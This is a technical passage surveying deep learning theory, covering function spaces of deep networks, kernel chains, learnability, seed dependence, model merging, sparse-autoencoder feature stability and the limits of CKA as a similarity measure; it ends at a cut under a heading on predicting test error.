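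In this limit, if a network has three or more hidden layers, all the neurons in a middle layer compute the same function h unless each layer also has random biases. Without those biases, the layer's kernel is σ(h(x))σ(h(x′)), which has only one feature. Trained networks do not look like this. Guth and colleagues, for example, found that about 30 directions mattered in one layer of their scattering network. The scaling that Bordelon and Pehlevan use avoids the collapse to one feature, but according to Chen, its function space is clear only when we train just part of the network.

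Chen's space also lacks a true norm. For ReLU networks, the complexity of a sum of functions can exceed the sum of their complexities, though only by a bounded factor. The theorems do not all cover the same networks, because the training result requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

### Compositions of simple layers

Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?*, start from splines, which are smooth or piecewise linear curves fitted through points. They measure the size of a function of one variable mainly by its total change in slope. For |x| this total is 2, because the slope goes from −1 to 1. For functions of several variables, they measure the change in slope in every direction, using integrals of the function over flat slices. A ReLU network with one hidden layer then has size Σ|vₖ| ‖wₖ‖ plus a term for its linear part, where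 vₖ and wₖ are the output and input weights of neuron k.

Parhi and Nowak define a deep function as a composition of such maps, f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾, and fix the number of outputs dₗ of each map in advance. They then look for a deep function that fits N examples while keeping the sum of the sizes of the maps small. They prove that some deep ReLU network solves this problem, with at most N·dₗ neurons in map l and connections that skip over each nonlinear layer. A variant of weight decay gives the same solutions. We can double a ReLU neuron's input weights and halve its output weights without changing the function, so penalising the squares of both amounts to penalising their product.

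Each map passes only dₗ numbers to the next. A low-rank covariance creates a similar bottleneck in a Gaussian rainbow network, but in that case training determines the bottleneck's width.

This theory measures the size of a decomposition of f, and one function can have many decompositions. If we double the output of the first map and halve the input of the second, f stays the same, but the sum of the sizes usually changes. The main theorem also bounds the number of neurons needed to fit N examples, which is different from a rate for approximating a known function. Parhi and Nowak point out that their results do not give a method for finding the solutions.

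### Chains of kernels

Heeringa, Spek and Brune (2025), in *Deep Networks are Reproducing Kernel Chains*, object that ordinary deep networks are not compositions of shallow ones, because composing two shallow networks inserts an extra linear layer between them. They compose the kernels rather than the networks.

Trained deep networks belong to reproducing kernel Banach spaces. Like a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), such a space has a norm that limits the value of a function at each point, but it need not have an inner product. Its kernel K(x, w) compares an input x with the parameters w of a neuron, whereas an RKHS kernel compares two inputs. For a neuron in a deep layer, w consists of a function g from the layer below and a bias b, and the kernel is σ(g(x) + b), times a factor that keeps it bounded. The functions in that layer's space are weighted sums or integrals of these neurons,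 and the norm of a function is the smallest total absolute weight needed to represent it.

With ReLU neurons and a suitable factor, Heeringa and colleagues' new framework produces exactly the neural tree spaces, with the same norms. The approximation rate for trees therefore also applies, including its poor dependence on depth. But the framework also covers other activation functions, and it gives a much better result for finite datasets.

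On N inputs, each neuron's activations are a list of N numbers. A layer can therefore have at most N linearly independent neurons, and we can write every other neuron in the layer as a weighted sum of those. All the neurons in the next layer can share the same N neurons instead of each needing its own branch. So N neurons per layer are always enough, whereas the earlier result for trees allowed the number to grow as a power of N. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and three hidden layers, the bound on the number of parameters falls from about 3 × 10²³ to 10 billion.

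This network has to match the original function only on the N inputs and may differ from it elsewhere. The original objection also applies here, because the readout of a layer with N independent neurons can produce any set of N labels, including random ones, so only the norm distinguishes one labelling from another. The fitting problem is convex if we allow every possible neuron at once, so it has no false minima. It is no longer convex once we restrict ourselves to a finite network and have to find its inner weights.

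### Where the rainbow kernel fits

Chen's space is the closest of these to the rainbow model. The two kernel recursions have the same form, so an infinitely wide rainbow network is a ladder if its weights have finite average squared length. Chen looks for the least complex ladder for each function, whereas Guth and colleagues use the ladder that training produced.

We can use Chen's theory to see what the learned covariances contribute. In a Gaussian rainbow layer, the average squared length of the weights is the trace of the covariance Cⱼ, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. The complexity of the network's function is therefore at most the length of the readout θ times the product of the square roots of the layers' traces. Suppose each of three hidden layers has 512 input directions, and training leaves 30 of them with variance 1 and the rest with none. Each trace is then 30 instead of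 512. For the same length of θ, the squared complexity bound falls by a factor of (512/30)³, or about 5,000, and so does the width needed for a given error. A low-rank covariance therefore reduces the width needed to approximate a function, provided the function depends only on the directions that remain.

Chen's theorem also suggests that outputs may converge faster than the rainbow theorem implies. The error in the rainbow theorem depends on how quickly the features align, and in image networks they can align extremely slowly. In Chen's theorem, the squared error falls as one over the width, whatever the features' eigenvalues. Both proofs draw neurons at random, but Chen's sets each weight with a formula that depends on the two neurons it connects, whereas a rainbow network uses a single rotation for the whole layer. Chen's bound also requires the covariance to have a finite trace, while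 the rainbow bound only requires its largest eigenvalue to be bounded. Apart from the noise left by initialisation, the eigenvalues of the measured covariances decay exponentially, so the learned part has a finite trace.

The rainbow RKHS partly avoids the objection about f(x)f(x′). Only the covariance of a Gaussian rainbow layer can vary, so the layer cannot produce an arbitrary kernel. For example, if the first layer's covariance has a single nonzero eigenvalue, along a direction u, then the ReLU features amount to the positive and negative parts of ⟨u, x⟩, and no choice of u turns these into an arbitrary f. However, the covariances come from networks that have already learned f, so although the kernel does not depend on the seed, it still depends on the function it is supposed to characterise.

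### What convolution adds

The general spaces above ignore the structure of images, whereas convolutional kernels build in locality. A convolutional layer's kernel is a sum over positions, and each term depends only on the patch at that position, so the RKHS of a single layer contains only sums of functions that each depend on one patch. If we also pool the activations over the whole image, every position must use the same function.

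These restrictions greatly reduce the number of functions to choose between. A single-colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 inputs, which give about 179 million different products of three pixels (allowing a pixel to repeat). A patch of 3 by 3 pixels gives only 165, so 1,024 patches give at most about 169,000. Pooling over the whole image reduces this to 165. A fixed kernel needs roughly as many examples as there are functions to distinguish, so locality can make an otherwise impractical problem easy. However, a single layer cannot combine information from distant patches, so tasks that require this need further layers.

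The other advantage is stability when an image is slightly deformed. For any function in an RKHS,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖,

so if a deformation barely moves the features, it barely changes any function of small norm. Suppose we stretch an image by 10%. A point 100 pixels from the centre moves by 10 pixels, but two points 3 pixels apart move by only 0.3 pixels relative to each other. Small patches therefore keep nearly the same content and mostly just change position, and pooling over a region much wider than 10 pixels removes most of the effect of that change. In 2017, Bietti and Mairal proved a bound of this form for deep convolutional kernels. It has one term for how sharply the deformation varies from place to place and another for the size of the displacement relative to the pooling region.

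Stability also depends on the kernel. For a wide ReLU layer with variance-1 Gaussian weights, scaled as before, two inputs of length 1 separated by a small angle θ have features about θ apart under the initialisation kernel. Under the neural tangent kernel, their features are about √(2θ/π) apart, because some neurons switch on or off between the two inputs and their gradients jump. At θ = 0.01, the distances are 0.01 and 0.08. A function of small norm can therefore change much more under the tangent kernel when the input changes slightly.

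Convolutional rainbow kernels have the same sum over positions, so locality carries over to them. Their stability also depends on the learned covariances, since a covariance with large eigenvalues can amplify small differences between patches.

### What training reaches

A function can be easy for a network to represent but impractical to learn. Suppose each input has 100 bits, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is the product of 32 of them, but we do not know which 32. The product depends only on the sum of those 32 bits, and it alternates between +1 and −1 as the sum increases in steps of 2. A network with one hidden layer can compute this product exactly with 33 ReLU neurons, and the function's Barron norm is at most about 1,100, counting each bias as a weight.

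Finding those neurons by gradient descent is hard. There are more than 10²⁶ ways to choose 32 bits out of 100. If a guess includes only 31 of the 32 right bits, its product agrees with the label exactly half the time, which is no better than chance, so gradient descent gets almost no signal that it is close. A moderate Barron norm guarantees that a small network can approximate the function and would generalise from a reasonable number of examples, but not that training will find that network.

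Bach had already identified this gap for networks with one hidden layer. The best fit to n examples in Barron space needs at most n neurons, but we do not know which ones, and finding the best neuron to add next is computationally hard for ReLU. Bach found no polynomial-time algorithm that kept the space's statistical advantages, and left open whether one exists. Chizat and Bach's proof that infinitely wide networks can reach the lowest loss does not settle this, because it gives no bound on training time.

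Some very simple networks have no gap between the tasks they can represent and the tasks they learn. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) studies a network whose activation function raises its input to a fixed power k, and gives an exact condition for which tasks the network can represent. For a task that combines two inputs as ma + nb, the condition is m + n = k, which fits the expansion of (A + B)ᵏ into terms AᵐBⁿ whose exponents add up to k. In 585 training runs on 39 tasks, all 510 runs on tasks that the network could not represent failed. Of the 75 runs on tasks that it could represent, 74 succeeded, and the other succeeded with longer training. But gradient descent has little room to go wrong in a network with so few options, so the result probably does not carry over to ReLU networks, for which the product of 32 bits is a counterexample.

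Extra labels can also close the gap. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers tasks in which each example has many labels, arranged in levels. Each label is the sign of a low-degree polynomial in the input, for the first level, or in the labels of the previous level, for later levels. The polynomials have coefficients of limited size, and their values stay at least 1 away from zero.

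The product of 32 bits fits this description if we add labels for intermediate results. Sixteen labels give the products of pairs of bits, eight more give the products of pairs of those labels, and so on, for 31 labels in five levels. To learn a label in the first level, a network only has to pick out one of 4,950 possible pairs. Each later level is just as easy to learn once the network has learned the one before.

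Daniely proves that stochastic gradient descent can learn any such hierarchy with a residual network (one in which each layer adds its output to its input), trained one layer at a time. For polynomials of fixed degree, the number of examples, network size and computing time all grow polynomially with the number of labels, the input dimension, the size of the coefficients and the inverse of the allowed error. The algorithm does not require information about which label belongs to which level. According to Daniely, earlier results of this kind covered only functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute, and most of those needed only depth two. With a suitable hierarchy, the new result covers any function that a circuit of polynomial size can compute.

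Whether training can learn a function therefore depends on the labels as well as on the function and the network. The product of 32 bits becomes practically unlearnable without the intermediate labels, but the function and its norm in every space described above stay the same, so no norm of f alone can capture this difference.

Daniely suggests that real data often contains such hierarchies, because people label simple things such as wheels and windows as well as complicated ones such as cars. Large language models might benefit in the same way from the variety of text on the internet. Daniely models a teacher's brain as a circuit and shows that enough labels, each a majority vote over randomly chosen parts of the circuit, create a learnable hierarchy. The claim about real data is still a conjecture. The theorem requires every training example to come with all of its labels, but a photograph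 in a typical dataset has only one. The theorem also doesn't cover training all the layers of a network together, as developers usually do.

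## What still depends on the seed?

If infinite-width theories describe real networks, differences between seeds should shrink as the networks get wider. Some observed differences do shrink, and others disappear in suitable coordinates. But if one feature can crowd out another during training, networks of any width could still end up with different kernels.

### Which neuron learns what

Every neuron in an ordinary layer can compute the same functions, so the starting weights, not the architecture, determine which neuron learns which feature (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, studies layers that treat neurons differently, for example by holding some weights constant. This can lead the same neuron to learn the same feature in every run, but only if the difference between neurons matters on the inputs the layer receives.

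Suppose a neuron is not connected to one pixel but is connected to a neighbouring pixel that is always a tenth as bright. The neuron can still respond to the first pixel's brightness by putting a weight ten times as large on the neighbour. Since weight decay penalises large weights, training will tend to assign this feature to a neuron connected directly to the first pixel. If the two pixels were equally bright, the difference in weight penalty would be much smaller, and the seed could again determine which neuron learns the feature.

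Most researchers leave the architecture alone and reorder the neurons after training. A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings that compute the same function. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) looks for the ordering that brings one network's weights closest to another's. Finding the best ordering for all layers at once is computationally hard, so its weight-matching method finds the best ordering for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing improves. This takes seconds to minutes and requires no data.

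After matching, the loss barrier between two networks vanished for handwritten digits and for very wide ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. This supports Entezari and colleagues' conjecture that reordering can remove the barriers between wide networks. But on ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%, and narrower networks still had a barrier even on CIFAR-10. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed by hand two solutions that no reordering can connect without a barrier. The absence of barriers must therefore depend partly on which solutions gradient descent finds.

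The formal version of the conjecture in *REPAIR* (2022) is stronger than it looks, because a single reordering of the first network must work for every second network. The second network could be the first in its original order, so a low-loss line must connect a network to its reordered copy. Another low-loss line connects that copy to any other solution. Two straight low-loss segments would therefore connect any two solutions without reordering either one, a consequence that Sharma and colleagues call curious.

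### Merging networks that do not match

Networks can also be merged when their neurons do not match. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* averaged the weights of independently trained networks without reordering their neurons. For VGG-11 at 16 times its usual width, the merged network was about 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the originals, compared with 7.0 points after weight matching. Accuracy also stayed high when the neurons were in random order.

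The merged network acts as an ensemble of the two original networks. At each layer, its activations are approximately the sum of theirs, halved once for every layer up to that point. In an 11-layer network, this makes the outputs about a thousand times smaller than the originals' average. The predicted classes stay the same, but the loss rises unless one rescales the outputs. *REPAIR* had already reported that neurons deep in averaged networks become nearly constant.

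For the two computations to coexist, each network's weights must respond very little to the other's activations. Suppose a layer's weights respond to only 30 directions, and the other network's activations point in random directions relative to these. On average, the weights then respond to 30/512, or 6%, of the activations' squared length at width 512, but only 0.4% at width 8,192. Low-rank weights, which Guth and colleagues also found, are therefore important. When *Do We Really Need Permutations?* raised the rank by weakening weight decay, merging failed.

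Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, choose the ordering of neurons that makes two networks interfere least, instead of the one that makes their weights most similar, as weight matching does. Networks reordered this way merge at smaller widths than networks left in their original order. They also merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, and two classifiers trained on different halves of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Weight matching works poorly on such pairs. The networks in each pair had learned different tasks, so merging well is weak evidence that two networks learned the same thing.

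Transformers have symmetries that reordering does not cover. Their layers pass information through a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. After a small change to how we write the normalisation steps, we can rotate this list and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it so that the output stays the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) combines this rotation with reorderings of neurons and attention heads. It finds straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained vision transformers, and between independently trained GPT-2 models.

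Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, transform both networks and adjust the rotations by gradient descent to reduce the loss along the path between them. They report almost no loss barrier for language models with 160 million parameters, and small barriers for models with billions.

These results fit the rainbow model's claim that networks from different seeds are the same up to a rotation. But the search reduces the barrier directly, so it could also succeed by finding rotations that stop the two networks from interfering with each other. Comparing the rotated activations would help distinguish these explanations.

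### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers who interpret language models often look for features that do not correspond to single neurons. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs each of the model's activation vectors as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The SAE is also initialised randomly, so its features could depend on both its own seed and the language model's.

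Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, isolated the first of these. They trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from one layer of a single GPT-2 model, presented in the same order, so only the SAEs' starting weights differed. Each SAE learned 16,384 directions. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if its cosine with some direction in that SAE was at least 0.7. The best match among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.14.

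On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of those SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable features were mostly rare, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them made little difference to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

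All 96 SAEs used the same activations, so the activation kernel was identical for all of them. We therefore cannot infer from their disagreements whether two GPT-2 models trained from different seeds would differ. But the disagreements show that networks with exactly the same kernel could still appear to have different features when researchers analyse each with one SAE.

The unstable features did not recur across SAEs, but the subspaces they spanned were similar. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They created 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, while features from the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Two directions are enough to describe a plane, so an SAE has many ways to divide it into features. Longer training does not seem to resolve the ambiguity in GPT-2,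 where about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that the most economical dictionary is unique if every activation combines a few features from some underlying set and the data contains varied enough combinations of them. Under these conditions, SAEs should agree, and smaller dictionaries should recover the most common features first. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 directions reappeared in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 directions. This experiment varied the size of the SAE, so it tests the theory but does not isolate the effect of the seed.

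The two studies are compatible. The uniqueness theorem requires that no small group of features is nearly linearly dependent, and any three directions in one plane are linearly dependent. So we expect common, well-separated features to recur across SAE seeds, and features crowded into a small subspace to vary with the seed.

One could measure the effect of the language model's own seed by training several models, fitting several SAEs to each, and rotating the models' activations into common coordinates before comparing features. If 75% of features recurred between SAEs fitted to the same model and 60% between SAEs fitted to different models, only the 15-point difference would be evidence of an effect of the model's seed.

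### Two equally useful features

Features could differ between seeds even without an SAE's ambiguity, because a task may have several equally good solutions. Suppose two features, u and v, are equally useful, and each of a layer's N neurons learns one of them. If s is the share of neurons that learn u, the layer's kernel is

k(x, x′) = s u(x)u(x′) + (1 − s) v(x)v(x′).

If each neuron's starting weights determine which feature it learns, with even odds and independently of the other neurons, then s averages ½ across seeds, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N). If instead the first feature to grow suppresses the other across the whole layer, then s is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of ½ whatever the width.

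| Width | Spread of s if neurons are independent | Spread of s if one feature takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 40,000 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |

We can also calculate the CKA between two networks if u and v are uncorrelated and equally strong. With independent neurons, two networks of width 4 whose shares of u are 0.75 and 0.25 have a CKA of 0.6, while two of width 400 with shares of 0.525 and 0.475 have a CKA of 0.995. If one feature takes over in each network, the CKA is 1 if both networks have the same feature and 0 otherwise, at any width. The average kernel over seeds is half u and half v in both cases, but no network has this kernel if one feature always takes over.

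Whether a feature with a small initial lead takes over depends on how the features grow. Suppose the network's output for a label of 1 is p + q, where p and q are the strengths of the two features. Each strength is the product of equal weights along a chain of layers. As p grows, the error shrinks, which also slows the growth of q. With two weights per chain, p and q always grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays fixed. With three, gradient descent makes each strength grow at a rate proportional to its 4/3 power, so the stronger feature grows by a larger percentage. If p starts at 0.001 and q at 0.00073, a 37% lead, they end near 0.90 and 0.10, a ninefold difference.

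### Frequencies in modular addition

Modular addition has many equally useful features. The network learns to add two numbers from 0 to p − 1, going back to 0 after p − 1, as the hours do on a clock. Trained networks often place each number a on a circle, using the coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), where the whole number k is the frequency. To score a candidate answer c, the network adds up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over its frequencies, a procedure that earlier studies derived and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

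When p = 31, a single frequency puts the right answer only 0.02 ahead of its nearest rivals. Using frequencies 1 and 5 together increases the lead to 0.49, so a few frequencies can be much better than one. But when p is prime, no single frequency is better than any other on the full addition table, because multiplying every number by 5, for example, keeps all the sums correct and turns frequency 1 into frequency 5.

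*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) examined small transformers trained on this task from five seeds, one main seed and four additional ones. The networks from the additional seeds each relied on three or four key frequencies, which differed by seed. Removing a network's key frequencies made it perform worse than chance, while removing all the others improved its performance. The study used p = 113, which allows 56 frequencies. If two networks each use four random frequencies and represent them equally strongly, the average CKA between their representations of the numbers is only about 0.07.

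Wide networks with one hidden layer behave differently. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) trained 512 neurons with p = 23. Each neuron specialised in a single frequency, and together they covered all 11. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) trained a network of 1,024 neurons on the numbers 0 to 14 and found that every frequency had nearly the same number of neurons. We would expect this if neurons settle on frequencies independently, and it would make the kernels of wide networks agree across seeds.

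According to *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), 2^(2n−1)(p − 1)/2 neurons are enough for such networks to cover every frequency when summing n numbers. For two numbers and p = 23, that is 88 neurons.

In smaller networks, the frequencies seem to compete. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) finds that when model size is limited, frequencies with larger signals and gradients are more likely to survive. The architecture probably matters too. In the networks with one hidden layer, each neuron has its own input weights, but in a transformer every neuron depends on the same representation of the input numbers, so a frequency that disappears from that representation is lost to the whole network.

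The order of the training data can also determine the frequencies a network learns. In *The Order Is The Message* (2026), one network trained on examples in an order with a regular stride, and its 14 strongest frequencies were all harmonics predicted from that stride. Another trained on them in a fixed random order, and its strongest frequency was the dominant frequency of that order. Widening the network would probably not remove this effect, just as it did not in the experiments of Vyas and colleagues.

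Networks that use different frequencies can still combine them in the same way. Researchers have identified at least two ways of combining frequencies, called the "clock" and the "pizza". *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports a statistic that distinguishes them, with values below 0.6 indicating a pizza. The statistic was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed, so all the networks seem to have learned the clock. The algorithm can therefore be the same across seeds even if the kernel is not.

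### Equal scores, different behaviour

In modular addition, every set of frequencies can give the right answers. On other tasks, two features may agree on the test data but disagree elsewhere. In 2020, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the new readout and the order of the data. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

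In 2022, D'Amour and colleagues reported similar differences in several other areas, including medical imaging. They called the problem underspecification, because the data and the training method allow several solutions with equal test scores.

The two-feature example shows how this can happen even in wide networks. Suppose u and v both equal the label, +1 or −1, on all the training and test data, and the network's output is su + (1 − s)v. Every seed then gives a perfect score. On new inputs where u = 1 and v = −1, the output is 2s − 1. If one feature has taken over, this is +1 or −1. If the neurons are independent, it is close to zero in a wide network, but its sign, which determines the predicted class, is still random. Two networks with nearly identical kernels could therefore classify all such inputs in opposite ways, though with little confidence.

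Studies of language models find that overall performance is more stable than some specific abilities. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training mostly went the same way across seeds, but a few runs were clear outliers. Wang and colleagues found that their four small models had similar large-scale structure, and that the differences between seeds were largest after the attention heads had begun to specialise.

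*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models benefit from training on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the bracket training raised the average score on a range of tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Researchers who used only one seed could have concluded either that the brackets helped with grammar or that they hurt it.

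*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities. At first the models agree because their predictions are all nearly uniform. They then converge sharply, diverge sharply, and slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster, and the smaller ones never reconverge. Convergence is also more reliable for frequent tokens and function words, such as "the", than for rare tokens and content words.

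The reconvergence in larger models fits the idea that differences between seeds shrink as models grow, but larger models are deeper as well as wider, so width may not be the cause. Some trace of the seed can also survive without affecting overall performance. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites evidence that language models can retain fingerprints of their training seed.

### What a single limit leaves out

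The mean-field theories predict one kernel for each architecture, dataset and training procedure. In the two-feature example, they would predict an even mixture of u and v, because neither feature starts with a lead in an infinitely wide network. In a finite network, one feature starts with a random lead of about 1/√N. If this lead grows exponentially, as other finite-width differences can, the time until that feature takes over would increase only with the logarithm of the width. A wide enough network would then stay close to the even mixture for any fixed training time, but one feature would eventually take over in a network of any fixed width if training continued. The limit theorem can therefore be correct even if no fully trained finite network has the kernel it describes.

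The rainbow model could accommodate this if we allowed the weight distributions to depend on the seed. All wide networks in which u took over could share one set of distributions, and those in which v took over could share another. The convergence theorem would then hold within each group. But the seed would determine which of several kernels a network learns, so a theory of learning would also have to predict the possible kernels and their probabilities.

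Comparing a few seeds might not reveal the difference. If two outcomes are equally likely, three seeds all have the same outcome a quarter of the time, while nine seeds do so only once in 256 times. A rarer outcome is easier to miss: if it occurs in 10% of runs, three seeds miss it 73% of the time and nine seeds miss it 39% of the time. A better test would train many seeds at several widths, with the data in the same order, and measure the similarity of every pair of networks. If the neurons are independent, the networks in every pair should become more alike as width increases. If one feature takes over, the pairs should form separate groups that become more distinct with width.

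## Does a shared kernel explain learning or only describe it?

When networks from different seeds have nearly the same kernel, it is tempting to conclude that the kernel explains why they learn the same thing. The argument runs as follows:

1. Networks trained on the same data from different seeds have the same kernel in their last hidden layer.
2. The kernel and the training labels determine the readout, up to a rotation.
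3. The networks therefore compute the same function.

The first premise is roughly true of some wide networks and false of others, such as transformers that learn different frequencies for modular addition. The second premise gets less attention, but it is weaker than the first when the kernels are similar but not identical.

### When the kernel fixes the function

Suppose the loss is the squared error plus λ times the squared length of the readout. Once training has converged, the gradient with respect to the readout is zero. The loss is strictly convex in the readout, so for given features only one readout has a zero gradient. That readout is the solution of kernel ridge regression with the final kernel, however the hidden layers reached their final state. So if two kernels are identical on both the training inputs and the new ones, the second premise holds exactly.

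Without a penalty, a shared kernel can fail to explain what a network learns. Lazy networks have the same kernel for every seed, but their outputs still contain the random starting function f₀.

Trained kernels are never quite identical, so we need to know how much a small difference matters. Let K be one network's table of kernel values on the training inputs, and let K + E be the other's. The first network's predictions on those inputs are

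f = K(K + λI)⁻¹y = y − λ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

Writing f′ for the second network's predictions and subtracting gives

f′ − f = λ(K + E + λI)⁻¹ E (K + λI)⁻¹ y.

Neither table has negative eigenvalues, so each inverse multiplies the length of a vector by at most 1/λ. Therefore

‖f′ − f‖ ≤ ‖E‖ ‖y‖ / λ,

where ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E stretches any vector. We cannot improve this much for small E. If one kernel has eigenvalue 0 along the label and the other has a small eigenvalue ε, the predictions differ by a fraction ε/(ε + λ) of the label, which is close to ε/λ. For new inputs the guarantee is weaker, and one term in it grows as 1/λ^(3/2) when the penalty shrinks.

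With λ = 0.01, keeping the change in the training predictions below 1% requires ‖E‖ to be at most 0.0001. Width alone doesn't guarantee this. In the untrained layer of width 10,000, a kernel value was typically off by about 0.008, and with 1,000 training inputs, errors of that size could make ‖E‖ as large as 8 in the worst case. Real networks can do much better. Vyas and colleagues found that networks of different large widths made nearly the same predictions on individual test examples.

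### A CKA of 0.9999 and a different answer

A high CKA does not guarantee a small enough E either. Let u, v and w be three patterns over the training inputs, each with mean zero and length 1, and all at right angles to one another. Ridge regression fits a share μ/(μ + λ) of a label that lies along a direction with eigenvalue μ. Here are two pairs of kernels, with λ = 0.01:

| Eigenvalues along u, v and w | CKA | Share of the label v that each network fits |
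|---|---|---|
| (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) | 0.9999 | 99% and 0% |
| (100, 1, 0) and (1, 100, 0) | 0.02 | 99% and 99.99% |

The kernels in the first pair have a CKA of almost 1, yet one network fits the label and the other fits none of it. Because ‖E‖ is 1, the stability bound guarantees only that their predictions differ by at most 100 times the length of the label. For two kernels of this size, CKA would have to be within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 1 to guarantee that the predictions agree to 1%.

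In the second pair, by contrast, both networks can fit any label made from u and v, but their CKA is close to zero because they represent the two patterns at different strengths. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that some pairs of networks compute the same function and are exactly aligned by the paper's own weaker standard of alignment, while their CKA tends to zero.

CKA misses the failure in the first pair because it is an average. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two networks agree on average over many possible tasks. For example, with a large penalty λ, the predictions are approximately Ky/λ. If y is random with equal variance in every direction, the average inner product between two networks' predictions is proportional to the sum of the products of matching kernel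 entries, which is the numerator of CKA. The pattern u dominates that average, so v has almost no effect on the score.

The effect of weak directions also depends on the size of the penalty, and it is largest in networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. With λ = 100, the first network would fit only 1% of the label v, and the two networks would make nearly the same predictions.

Guth and colleagues found that the variance of activations along the m-th principal direction falls roughly as 1/m. Suppose two networks each have 10,000 such directions, share the first 100, and have nothing in common in the rest. Their CKA is 0.994, although 47% of each network's variance is in directions the other lacks. Their Procrustes similarity is only 0.53, which corresponds to a relative error of 0.94 after alignment. The error in the last few layers of ResNet-18 was about that large, so those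 layers could differ a great deal between networks and still have a CKA near 1.

The counterexample is less worrying for the labels used in training. In the two-layer linear network we solved by hand, gradient descent tripled the kernel's eigenvalue along the labels, so that direction became the strongest. The counterexample is more worrying for a new task, or for fine distinctions within the original one, since these may depend on directions that training left weak.

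### One function, many kernels

Networks can compute the same function with very different kernels, so the argument doesn't work in reverse either. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out every optimal solution of a linear network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. But the hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x, and the kernel changes with them unless Q is a rotation.

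This leaves a lot of freedom. On a small task about a hierarchy of items, Braun and colleagues arranged a network's hidden representations of the items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the optimal outputs. They also took a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on handwritten digits, and reshaped its activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

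Two kinds of solution have a unique kernel. One minimises the total squared weights, and the other minimises the squared hidden activations plus the squared readout weights. Within each kind, solutions differ only by a rotation, so the data determines the kernel. The two kernels generally differ unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Braun and colleagues then ask what might push a network towards one of these solutions. Robustness to noise in the weights does, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't, because both depend only on the function W₂W₁. For example, adding independent noise of variance s² to both weights of the network f(x) = awx, with aw = 2, gives an expected squared error of s²(a² + w²) + s⁴ at x = 1. The first term is 5s² when a = 1 and w = 2. Its minimum is 4s², when a² = w² = 2, and the hidden kernel is then 2xx′.

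The ReLU experiments gave similar results. Braun and colleagues expanded trained networks in ways that left the function unchanged, for example by adding neurons whose outputs the next layer ignores. The expanded networks had the same test accuracy as the originals, but it fell faster when the researchers added noise to the weights.

Networks with equal outputs can have different kernels, which strengthens the case for taking kernel agreement seriously. If equally accurate networks have similar kernels, something in training must favour those kernels. It could be weight decay or the implicit regularisation of gradient descent. Braun and colleagues do not study which solutions training reaches.

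Their results also suggest caution about similarity scores. When they used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's, success depended mainly on which kinds of solution they compared, and less on whether the networks computed the same function.

### Predicting test error

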